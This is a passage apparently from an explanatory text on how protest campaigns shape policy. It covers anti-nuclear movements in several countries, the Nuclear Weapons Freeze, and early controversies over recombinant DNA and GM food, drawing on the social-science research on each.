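Marchers calling for peace in Syria weakened the asylum protest, even though hardly any Belgian politician opposed that goal. A vague message makes it harder for an official to see what she should do, which is one reason campaigners frame their message carefully. In the dispute over the solvent plant, lorries are a problem for the highways department, and the obvious remedy is a wider road. If residents can persuade people that the problem is vapour in a classroom, it becomes one for parents and health inspectors, and the obvious remedy is more distance between the plant and the school.

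A new frame can move a dispute to a different authority. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used American nuclear power as one of their main cases. They found that a small circle of officials, experts and companies often controls a policy for years, helped by the policy's favourable public image. Critics who lose inside that circle look for another venue, such as a court, a state government or a different legislative committee, with other members and other rules about what counts as relevant. If the new venue takes up the complaint, journalists have something official to report. Their coverage damages the policy's image, which gives more venues a reason to get involved. Long periods without change can then end suddenly.

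A group with little money needs to persuade only one authority that has the power to act and some reason to care. For example, when an English judge refused to hear Greenpeace's case over the Brent Spar, the European Parliament was still willing to pass a resolution.

But court cases need lawyers, so Lipsky's threshold applies here too. Companies can also look for friendlier venues. A manufacturer that is losing in a city council may ask the national legislature to remove the council's authority over the matter, and it can usually afford to try several venues at once.

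### Being ready when something goes wrong

Some campaigns wait years for an accident to draw attention to their problem. John Kingdon, who interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three processes that develop largely independently of each other: problems come to notice, specialists work out proposals, and elections or shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window is a short period when advocates can attach a proposal to a problem that politicians want to act on. If nobody has a proposal ready, the window may close before anyone can write one.

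A focusing event can open such a window. Thomas Birkland, who studied oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents, defined it as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time, so officials can't settle on an explanation before anyone else hears of it. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without agreeing on a general law. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska.

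Birkland also found that disasters differ in whether an organized group is ready to use them to demand new policy. Environmental groups were ready after an oil spill, but no comparable movement existed after a hurricane, even if the damage was much greater.

This route probably suits a poor group best, because an accident brings publicity that the group could never buy. The group still needs people who know the subject, a proposal short enough to explain on the radio, and a journalist who will take its calls. It can't choose when an accident happens, though, and its opponents will offer their own explanation. If they convince the public that one careless captain caused the spill, the public may decide that replacing the captain is enough.

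### Going to the company

A group can also try to change what a company does without using the law, which the economist David Baron calls private politics. Activists threaten something the company values, such as its customers or its reputation, and the company gives way if it expects the damage to be worse than conceding. King (2011) describes a related idea in research on protest, that tactics such as marches and boycotts work mainly by disrupting a target's resources and routines.

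King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, measured how share prices responded to protests against publicly traded corporations that the New York Times covered between 1962 and 1990. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, prices fell by between 0.4 and 1.0 per cent on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, and the falls were larger when the stories were longer. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a paper loss of $40 million to $100 million.

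King and Soule had expected large protests to harm share prices more than small ones, and boycotts to harm them more than other tactics. BYU, where King then worked, reports that they found no effect of either. Belgian politicians, by contrast, did notice the size of protests. Politicians may count marchers because marchers vote, while investors care about how bad the publicity will be. A group that can bring out thirty people and interest one good reporter may therefore find it easier to affect a company's share price than to influence a legislator.

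The fall in share price doesn't show that any company changed its conduct, and a manager who expects the shares to recover may just wait. The sample also leaves out protests that the newspaper ignored, and most small groups are ignored. A privately held company has no daily share price for a protest to lower, though it may still worry about its customers, staff and investors.

### Do militants help or hurt?

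Small groups sometimes decide that only something outrageous will get them noticed. More moderate groups in the same movement then have to consider the radical flank effect, in which militant actions can make moderate demands look reasonable by comparison or make the whole cause look irrational.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported a movement's moderate faction more when another faction used radical tactics. Radical demands did not have this effect.

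This need not contradict the Belgian evidence that broken windows made politicians agree less with the marchers. Wouters and Walgrave showed a single demonstration with troublemakers in it, whereas Simpson and colleagues described two separate factions. Militants may help moderates only if the audience can tell them apart, which is often impossible in a news report of a minute or less.

The sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside funding for moderate American civil rights organisations rose sharply in the 1960s as black protest became more militant and riots broke out. Donors apparently wanted to strengthen the people they could talk to. In McCarthy and Zald's terms, the militants helped to mobilise resources for the moderates.

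Gamson found that groups which used violence did better on average than those which didn't. But he thought violence tended to come from groups that were already growing confident, so it may have been a sign of strength more than a cause of success. Few of the groups he studied used violence. In the online experiments, people only said which faction they supported, so the results don't show whether laws would change.

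### What if the fear is mistaken?

A campaign can succeed at every one of these steps even if the alarm it raises is false. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this case in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example. A vivid story about a poisoned child makes poisoning seem common, so they talk about it. Others hear the talk and assume that so many people must know something. Still others doubt the danger but keep quiet because they don't want to seem indifferent to poisoned children. Politicians then see what looks like overwhelming public concern, although much of it comes from people repeating one another.

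Kuran and Sunstein called the activists who start such cascades availability entrepreneurs. One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. In the late 1970s residents led by Lois Gibbs, a local mother with no political experience, campaigned until the government paid for families to move away. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites nationwide. The case is a strong example of a poor group setting an agenda. Kuran and Sunstein thought there was only weak evidence that the dump had seriously harmed residents' health, and that the money the country then spent on waste sites would have saved more lives elsewhere. They wanted more protection for regulators from sudden public pressure, and more use of scientific review and cost-benefit analysis. They accepted that cascades can also do good by drawing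 attention to a real danger that officials have neglected.

Their remedy works only if the official assessment is a good standard for judging the fear. Brian Wynne found a case in Cumbria where it was not. In June 1986, after Chernobyl, the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said the restrictions would last about three weeks. Its scientists had relied on their knowledge of how caesium behaves in clay soils, which hold on to it. The hills had acid, peaty soils, where grass kept taking up the caesium and sheep kept eating the grass. Some farms remained under restrictions for more than 25 years. The farmers knew their land and how their sheep grazed, but hardly anyone had asked them.

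Sheila Jasanoff, who compared the regulation of chemicals and biotechnology in several countries, argued that experts make choices no experiment can settle. They must decide which harms to count, how much evidence is enough and who should bear the risk until that evidence is available. Regulators in different countries have reached different decisions about a chemical from much the same studies. Citizens who reject an official estimate may have misunderstood it, but they may also disagree with one of those choices.

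None of this shows that the citizens are right about the facts. Wynne and Jasanoff give good reasons to examine an official assessment, but Kuran and Sunstein's warning about repetition still applies, because a thousand people repeating the same story add no evidence beyond the original source. Social pressure can also keep people quiet about a danger, as it may have done with the Cumbrian farmers who had suspicions about Sellafield, and critics who study headlines would miss such cases.

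A group's success in changing the agenda is not evidence of whether its fear was sound. Mistakes are easier to correct when other people can check the claim. Anyone with a working sampling line could measure the oil in the Brent Spar, so Greenpeace's error about it did not last. If a group warns of something that has never happened, there may be no measurement to settle the matter, and a mistaken alarm can last as long as a justified one.

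## What did anti-nuclear campaigns change, and why more in some countries than in others?

In the 1970s, people in most rich democracies campaigned against nuclear power. The campaigns were broadly similar across countries. People mainly feared accidents and radioactive waste, and they marched, sued and occupied building sites. But Austria never switched on the reactor it had built, while France came to get about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Because the campaigns were so similar, factors outside them probably explain part of the difference.

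In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt (1986) compared anti-nuclear campaigns in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and looked to features of the state to explain why their effects differed. A political opportunity structure is the set of state features that make it easier or harder for outsiders to be heard and to block decisions. Kitschelt divided these features into two groups. The first group affects how open a state is to outside demands, and includes how many parties compete, how independent parliament is of the government, and whether new groups can get a hearing from officials. The second affects how able a state is to carry out a policy it has chosen. A state is better able to do so when its government is centralised, controls the industry concerned and has little to fear from the courts.

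The two dimensions give four combinations, and he had one country for each.

| | Strong at carrying out policy | Weak at carrying out policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to outside demands | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to outside demands | France | West Germany |

In Sweden the political parties took up the conflict, so activists had less reason to stage occupations. The Centre Party, which opposed nuclear power, led a new coalition into office in 1976 after four decades of Social Democratic rule, and the coalition broke up over the issue two years later. In a 1980 referendum, about 40 per cent of voters chose the fastest phase-out on offer, according to the historian Kirchhof. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, but the utilities meanwhile finished the reactors they were already building.

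American activists could get a hearing from regulators, judges and state legislatures. Their efforts did not lead to a national decision to give up nuclear power, but they delayed individual projects by years. In West Germany, the established parties all supported nuclear power at first, so opponents protested in the streets. They also found that courts and state governments could delay a plant the national government wanted. French opponents could neither get a serious hearing nor stop construction.

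Kitschelt distinguished three kinds of result a movement can achieve: gaining access to decisions, changing policy, and changing the political system itself. The West German Green Party, founded in 1980 largely by people from this conflict, is the clearest example of the third. The five levels of influence don't include this kind of result, though it proved very important.

He also measured how late plants originally due between 1976 and 1980 were running by 1984. French plants were 16 months late on average and Swedish ones 26, while the average delay was 56 months in West Germany and 86 in the United States. The United States and West Germany, the two states that were weak at carrying out policy, had by far the longest delays. Sweden was much more open than France, yet its plants ran only ten months later on average. Protesters' ability to slow a reactor down therefore seems to have depended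 less on whether anyone listened to them than on whether they could find a veto point, a step such as a permit, court case or referendum where an objection can stop a decision.

Kitschelt's comparison can't prove much because it has only one country in each of its four categories, so anything else peculiar to France could explain the French result just as well. He did consider one rival explanation, that the French government had to protect nuclear power from challengers because France had a weak energy industry and no strong domestic oil companies. He replied that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, yet both retreated from an all-out commitment to nuclear power.

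### Four reactors

Wyhl is a village in the West German state of Baden-Württemberg. On 18 February 1975, the day after work began on a nuclear power station there, several hundred local people occupied the site. Many were farmers and winegrowers who thought vapour from the cooling towers would bring fog and spoil the grapes. Police removed them two days later. On 23 February about 28,000 people came, and some of them retook the site and held it until November. The state premier, Hans Filbinger, warned that without the Wyhl plant the lights would start to go out by the end of the decade.

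A court in Freiburg withdrew the building permit in 1977, and a higher court restored it in 1982. Such reversals were typical. As late as 1986, Kitschelt could find no case in West Germany or the United States in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a nuclear licence, so he thought other scholars had overrated litigation. But the lawsuit had delayed the project by five years. In that time the region had not run short of power, the state government had stopped seeing the plant as urgent, and nobody ever built it. I think Kitschelt was a little too harsh about litigation, because the opponents lost this case but the delay still helped them stop the plant.

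A utility planned two reactors at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast. The Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of local opponents and peace activists founded in 1976, trained its members in non-violence and organised them into small groups. About 2,000 people walked onto the site on 30 April 1977, and police arrested 1,414 of them the next day. Many refused bail and spent up to two weeks in National Guard armouries. In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) credits the civil disobedience at Seabrook, and at Diablo Canyon in California, with drawing national attention and stimulating protests elsewhere in the country.

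The occupation did not stop construction. Opponents had more success with evacuation plans, which federal regulators required for every plant after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Seabrook's emergency zone extended into Massachusetts, and in 1986 the governor there, Michael Dukakis, refused to submit a plan. The utility had finished one reactor by then but could not run it commercially until 1990. That reactor is still running, but the utility went bankrupt in 1988 and never completed the second.

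The French movement's largest march, on 31 July 1977, was also its worst defeat. About 60,000 people marched, despite a ban, towards Creys-Malville, east of Lyon, where the state utility and its partners were building the Superphénix. This was a fast-breeder reactor, designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it consumes. Police fired grenades, killing Vital Michalon, a 31-year-old teacher, and maiming several other people. The national movement never recovered its strength. The Superphénix began to supply electricity in 1986. After years of breakdowns and high costs, a coalition government that included the Greens announced its closure in 1997.

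The violence probably frightened moderate supporters away, but West German opponents had also fought the police, at Brokdorf and Grohnde, within the previous year, and the German programme still slowed down. French activists also went to court. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (1998), Elizabeth Heger Boyle's comparison of Kitschelt's four countries, finds considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France as well as in West Germany and the United States. But hardly any French official who could stop construction had a reason to do so.

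Anti-nuclear campaigners did win at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance was stubborn and François Mitterrand cancelled the planned reactors after he became president in 1981. His government also let communities hold referendums on new plants, although regional bodies could overrule the results.

Austria had one finished reactor, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, put it to a referendum on 5 November 1978, expecting to win, and hinted that he would resign if he lost. This gave some conservatives who did not oppose nuclear power a reason to vote no. Voters rejected the plant by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Kreisky stayed on, and in December parliament banned the production of electricity by nuclear fission. If roughly 15,000 people had voted the other way, Austria would have become a nuclear country and the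 campaign would be counted as a failure.

### Eighteen countries instead of four

The outcome at Zwentendorf is hard to explain by Austria's political institutions, which gave outsiders few ways to influence decisions. Kolb thought researchers had compared the same few countries too often, so *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* covers anti-nuclear campaigns in 18 countries before the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

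He first needed a better measure of success than nuclear power's share of electricity. Switzerland got 37 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power and Canada only 12 per cent, yet he judged the Swiss movement far more successful, because Switzerland had planned to build many more reactors than it did. So for each country he counted the reactors that industry had intended to run and calculated what share of them it never built or had to abandon. He then tested which features of a country were associated with a high share. He repeated the test without Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had planned nuclear programmes but never started them.

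| Did this go along with fewer reactors than planned? | All 18 countries | The 14 that had started building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians split over nuclear power | Yes, most strongly | Yes, most strongly |
| Public hostile to nuclear power | Yes | Yes, less strongly |
| Small population | Yes | No |
| Institutions with many points of access | No | Yes |
| Strong protest movement | No | No |
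| Voters who often switch parties | No | No |
| Little dependence on imported energy | No | No |

Campaigns did best where governments had not yet invested in reactors. Kolb explains this by sunk costs. A government that has spent nothing can drop a plan to avoid years of conflict, but one that has paid for reactors defends them, so its opponents can only obstruct construction. To do that, they need institutions that give them access points, which would explain why institutions mattered only among the 14.

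Kolb and Kitschelt measured openness differently, so this result confirms Kitschelt less than it appears to. Kolb's index adds up six features, including federalism, referendums and strong courts. It places West Germany among the most open countries and Sweden among the fairly closed ones, whereas Kitschelt had them the other way round. Kitschelt counts much of what Kolb calls openness as weakness in carrying out policy. Read that way, Kolb's result fits the delay figures well, since both suggest that outsiders gain more from being able to block a policy than from being able to voice their views on it. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* likewise attributes the delays in Germany and Switzerland to the courts, the federal system and direct democracy.

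The row on protest movements shows that large movements did no better than small ones when Kolb compared countries. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* similarly concludes that neither a critical public nor sizeable protest is enough to change nuclear policy. Protesters may still have mattered by helping to divide politicians, and Kolb's correlations can't show whether the protests or the divisions came first. Hostile publics and divided politicians also tended to occur in the same countries, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

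Another problem with his measure is that it counts every planned reactor that wasn't built as a loss to the programme, even if the utility simply ran out of money. That was a very common reason in the United States.

### What changed before Three Mile Island?

Baumgartner and Jones classified decades of American magazine articles and congressional hearings on civilian nuclear power, a case that did much to shape their idea of moving a dispute to a new venue. In the 1950s the coverage was mostly enthusiastic. A small circle made the decisions: the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors; a joint committee of Congress that shared its hopes for them; and the companies that built and ran the plants.

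By the early 1970s critical articles outnumbered favourable ones. Engineers in government laboratories had questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critical experts, used their doubts in public hearings. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to review the environmental effects of each reactor properly, which delayed licences for more than a year. Other committees of Congress began to hold hearings, often with critics as witnesses. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two years later California banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste.

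Each change made the next a little easier, which largely fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of venues. Citizen groups brought some of the lawsuits and filled some of the hearing rooms, but much of the shift was due to people with official or professional standing, namely dissenting scientists and ambitious members of Congress.

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a valve at the plant stuck open, the operators misread their instruments, and about half of one reactor's core melted. The plant released little radiation, but the country watched for days while officials contradicted one another about whether people should leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then issued no operating licences for nearly a year and rewrote many of its rules.

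The accident therefore drew vast attention to arguments that critics had already been making for a decade. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that earlier discussion and media coverage shaped how the public responded. It advises people who expect an AI accident to influence coverage beforehand. Beck's theory fits the damage that the contradictory statements did to the authorities, but it accounts less well for the years before the accident, when public confidence was already weakening without a disaster.

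Anti-nuclear protest in the United States peaked after Three Mile Island and then fell quickly to a low level. Giugni thinks it fell partly because the industry had nearly collapsed, leaving little to protest against.

### Protest or the interest rate?

Many economists would say that protests had little to do with the cancellation of American reactors. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, doubling every ten years, and utilities ordered power stations expecting this to continue. Growth then fell to less than half that rate, so they no longer needed the plants. Meanwhile, reactors turned out to cost two or three times the original estimates, and interest rates rose into double figures. Utilities also cancelled coal-fired plants in the same period, although protesters had not targeted those.

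I think this argument is right about most of the cancellations, but high interest rates also made the delays caused by protest more expensive. Suppose a utility has borrowed $2 billion for an unfinished reactor that earns nothing. A year's delay costs it $80 million in interest at 4 per cent and $240 million at 12 per cent. A lawsuit that would have been a nuisance in 1965 could therefore help to ruin a company in 1980, even though the people who filed it had no more power.

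It is just as hard to tell how much the campaigns changed regulation. Kitschelt cites research finding that higher spending on nuclear safety studies led to new requirements and further delays. Public pressure may have helped to raise that spending, but what engineers learned from running large reactors would have led to stricter rules anyway.

France also had an oil crisis and expensive credit, but it kept building. Its state-owned utility could borrow with the state's backing and built the same few designs repeatedly. Costs and interest rates alone can't explain the difference between the two countries, because governments decided who would bear them. Kolb attributes the French programme's slight shrinkage to foreseeable overcapacity, which is again the economists' explanation.

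Zwentendorf is the clearest case of opposition, rather than building costs, stopping a nuclear plant. Austria had already paid for and finished the reactor, so high building costs were no longer a reason to leave it idle. Without opponents, Austria would not have held the referendum in which voters rejected the plant.

Researchers can pick single cases like these to suit their argument, so some have turned to statistics. Marco Giugni studied anti-nuclear, environmental and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. He compared three ways protest might work. It might change policy directly. It might first win over the public or politicians, who then change the policy. Or it might work only while the public or politicians are already on the movement's side, which he called a joint effect.

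*The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (Giugni and Yamasaki, 2009) reports that joint effects were the strongest of the three overall. Environmental movements did best and peace movements worst. The results for nuclear power alone were less consistent. In Italy, protest had an effect both directly and together with political allies, though there was not enough polling to test the role of public opinion. In Switzerland, none of the tests found an effect. In the United States, protest had a weak effect in combination with public opinion.

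The American result is easy to overstate. Giugni counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times. Years that combined more protest with more public opposition to new plants tended to be followed by slower growth in nuclear power's share of electricity. The relationship was moderate in size (a standardised coefficient of −0.49), but it rested on 16 yearly observations and met only the loosest of his thresholds for statistical significance. He found no such effect on the number of construction permits. He also measured output just one year later. Reactors take many years to build, so a fall in output within a year is more likely to come from plants that stood idle for repairs, as several did after Three Mile Island. The accident could have caused the protest, the public opposition and the lost output. Giugni acknowledges that he included no control variables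 and warns readers to treat the statistics with caution.

He and Yamasaki later reanalysed the same material with a method that looks for combinations of conditions. They compared eight periods of nuclear policy, four with a lot of protest and four with little, and checked for a change five years afterwards. Among the high-protest periods, policy changed only after Italy in 1986, and among the low-protest ones, only after Switzerland in 1988 and 1989. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the Swiss voted in 1990 for a ten-year halt on new plants. Both votes came after Chernobyl, in countries that let citizens vote on such questions. I give more weight to Chernobyl and the right to a referendum than to the number of marches.

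A review of Giugni's book *Social Protest and Policy Change* explains why nobody has settled what anti-nuclear campaigns changed. The events that prompt protests also shift public opinion and alarm officials, so researchers see all three change together and cannot easily separate the effect of the protests.

### A majority against an arms race

While reactor orders were dwindling, another American movement, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze, had far more supporters. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The defence analyst Randall Forsberg drafted its founding appeal in 1980. The demand was short and easy to explain, and it did not require trusting the Soviet Union, because both sides would stop and could check on each other. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, in what Giugni calls probably the largest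 demonstration ever. That autumn voters approved the freeze in most of the states that had it on the ballot. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding resolution in its favour.

The arms build-up continued. American missiles arrived in Western Europe at the end of 1983, and a year later Ronald Reagan won re-election in 49 of the 50 states. Giugni found that more peace protest in one year was associated with more sympathetic statements from politicians in the next, and also with higher defence spending, though he doesn't suggest that the protests caused the increase. His explanation is that governments have less room to give way on foreign policy because they have to consider what other states will do.

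The Freeze also lacked most of the advantages that had helped opponents of reactors. Weapons programmes needed no licence from a local authority, and no referendum could bind the president. Austria could leave Zwentendorf idle on its own, but a freeze also required Soviet agreement. Some members of Congress voted for the resolution and then for a new missile. Giugni describes the movement as co-opted by political elites, after which it shrank as quickly as it had grown.

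Reagan changed his language from 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Some historians give the peace movements part of the credit, arguing that they made arms control politically attractive. Others credit Gorbachev or the arms build-up. The wider public took an interest in nuclear weapons policy during the Freeze campaign, but the sociologist David Meyer writes that it does so only occasionally and that policy is usually left to experts.

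For each of the five campaigns, the entries below record what happened at each of the five levels of influence, whether or not the campaign caused it.

| Campaign | Attention | Terms of debate | Procedure | Commitment | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyhl | National | Local harm and reactor safety, alongside power supply | Hearings in two courts | State government shelved the plant | Nobody built it |
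| Zwentendorf | National | Whether to have nuclear power at all | Referendum | Legal ban | The reactor never ran |
| Seabrook | National | Whether people could get away in time | Dispute over evacuation plans | None to stop the plant | One reactor runs, the other was abandoned |
| Creys-Malville | National, much of it about the violence | Little change | None | None at the time | The reactor ran, then closed two decades after the march |
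| Freeze | International | Halting the race, alongside keeping up | State ballots, vote in the House | Non-binding resolution | No freeze |

All five campaigns got attention, including the two that failed. At Wyhl, I think the campaign was the main reason for the delay, while falling demand for electricity was much of the reason for the final decision. Seabrook's second reactor was cancelled mainly because of its owner's financial problems.

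### Did the victories last?

The West German movement waited longest for its largest success. The Greens entered the national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats, and a 2002 law limited how long the remaining reactors could run. Angela Merkel's government extended those limits in 2010. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel, a physicist who had defended nuclear power, closed the oldest German reactors within days. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, the state where Wyhl is. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023.

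*Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a study from Colorado College, argues that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima rested on 40 years of organising and an earlier phase-out law, and was not just a reaction to the disaster. People in France and Britain saw the same pictures from Fukushima, but their anti-nuclear movements and Green parties were weaker, and both countries kept their reactors. This fits Birkland's finding that a disaster changes policy mainly where an organised group is ready to use it. In Germany, that group had also become a party that could take votes from the government.

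Elsewhere, governments have been undoing such decisions. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament voted by a large majority to repeal its 2003 phase-out law. The Italian cabinet approved a draft law that year to bring back nuclear power, which voters had rejected in 1987 and 2011. Also in 2025, the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new plants, the Danish government agreed to study newer reactor types that it had long excluded, and Sweden's parliament approved state support for new reactors. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in May 2025. In the United States, the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, plans to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres.

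Politicians gave climate change, expensive gas and rising demand for electricity as their reasons. These have little to do with whether the original fears were sound, and a campaign has little influence over any of them. Reactor closures have lasted better than laws, because one vote can repeal a law that took years of work, while closed reactors are harder to bring back. Germany is already dismantling many of its own, so a later government that changed its mind would have to build new ones at today's prices.

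It also means a mistake lasts. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared the German electricity system after 2011 with an estimate of how it would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and gas plants and imports replaced most of the lost output, and that the extra air pollution caused roughly 1,100 deaths a year. Burning more coal also released more carbon dioxide. Nobody died of radiation in a German nuclear accident in the decades the reactors ran. By these figures, the campaign led to many more deaths than it can be shown to have prevented.

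Defenders of the exit reply that German coal use and emissions from electricity fell substantially between 2011 and 2023, because wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank. The coalition that passed the phase-out law also passed the law that paid for much of this growth, and some of that second law's strongest supporters came from the anti-nuclear movement. Defenders add that not having had a disaster doesn't show how likely one is, and that Germany still has no permanent store for its nuclear waste.

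The reply is fair about the trend, but it doesn't address the economists' question of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. The same wind turbines could then have replaced coal. Governments, not campaigners, chose to keep the coal plants open, under pressure from mining regions and their unions. But four decades of protest had made closing reactors the priority, and in 2011 hardly anyone in German politics was prepared to argue for closing coal plants first.

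## What did campaigns against genetic engineering change?

Genetic engineering means changing an organism's DNA in a laboratory, often by moving a gene from one species into another. Opponents of nuclear power usually needed a court, a referendum or a government to stop a reactor. Opponents of genetically modified (GM) food found they could apply pressure through supermarkets, because farmers have little reason to plant a crop that supermarkets refuse to buy. Scientists had started the debate over genetic engineering about twenty years before GM food went on sale.

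### The scientists' pause

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from two organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus could infect the people who handled it.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg and his colleagues couldn't enforce this moratorium, but as far as anyone knows, other researchers observed it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre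 on the Californian coast to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The riskier ones would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, adopted similar rules for the scientists it funded, with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4.

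The organisers of Asilomar had left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the programme. This made agreement much easier, but it also limited who was qualified to take part, since microbiologists know more than anyone else about leaks and weakened bacteria. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' organisation, had sent the meeting an open letter asking for the public to have a say. The grievance was on record, but the choice of topic kept it out of the meeting, which comes close to what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision. Still, these scientists had interrupted their own work before anyone was known to have fallen ill, whereas Beck expected specialists to go ahead first and let everyone else find out later.

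### Cambridge asks its residents

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings in the summer of 1976. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also voted to set up a review board.

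Some people advised the city manager to appoint a board of supporters and opponents of the research, along with a few neutral citizens. In a City of Cambridge letter (1976), he told the council that he had rejected this idea because it would tend to create antagonism. He instead appointed residents who did no research of this kind. Cambridge Day mentions a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. Accounts differ on whether the board had seven, eight or nine members. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would.

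According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead safely under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by 90 days, but Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that he got only 30. In February 1977 the council adopted the board's recommendations with no votes against, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even Vellucci voted for them. The moratorium had lasted about seven months.

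The main change was that the NIH's rules became local law. The NIH could bind only the researchers it funded, whereas the City of Cambridge's ordinance (1977) covered anyone who did such work in the city. It also added requirements, such as a manual of all the procedures a laboratory would use.

The board largely left the research itself alone, and it accepted most of the NIH's judgement about which experiments were dangerous. It did not deal with commercial production, and the council had to revive it in 1980 to study that (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge in large numbers. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978.

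The Harvard Crimson's *Town Gown Relations* calls the council's action an important precedent for citizen control over scientific work. In Beck's terms, Cambridge changed one of the relations of definition by making scientists explain themselves to a nurse and a clerk, but it left the scientists' standard of proof almost unchanged. The case is weaker evidence of what people without standing can do, because the opponents had a mayor and a Nobel laureate on their side. It counts against the idea that ordinary people always panic about a new technology, though these residents had a hundred hours to think about it, which newspaper readers seldom have.

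### Soya that nobody could avoid

In 1996 American farmers harvested the first large crop of soya that the chemical company Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. Farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The European Union had already approved imports of the beans, and that autumn grain merchants mixed them with ordinary soya and shipped them to Europe. Greenpeace activists met some of the ships. More than half of processed foods contained some soya, so shoppers could hardly avoid the new beans, and labels did not show which foods contained them.

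Bernauer's *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003) says that most analysts see 1996 and 1997 as the turning point in the controversy. GM soya and maize reached world markets in those years, and scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep.

Shoppers had been willing to buy some GM food. From February 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well for more than two years. The purée was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, whereas the soya gave customers neither a choice nor a lower price.

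Monsanto's customers were farmers, mostly in America, who didn't much care what British shoppers thought. Their crops passed through grain merchants, food manufacturers and supermarkets before reaching those shoppers. A handful of supermarket chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many under their own names, so a scare about a product could damage the chain's reputation. The chains also gained almost nothing from genetically modified (GM) soya. In March 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Once one chain had made such a promise, its competitors had to explain why they hadn't. British newspapers took up the subject in February 1999, with headlines about "Frankenstein food". By the end of April, Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco had made similar promises, as had the British arms of the food manufacturers Unilever and Nestlé.

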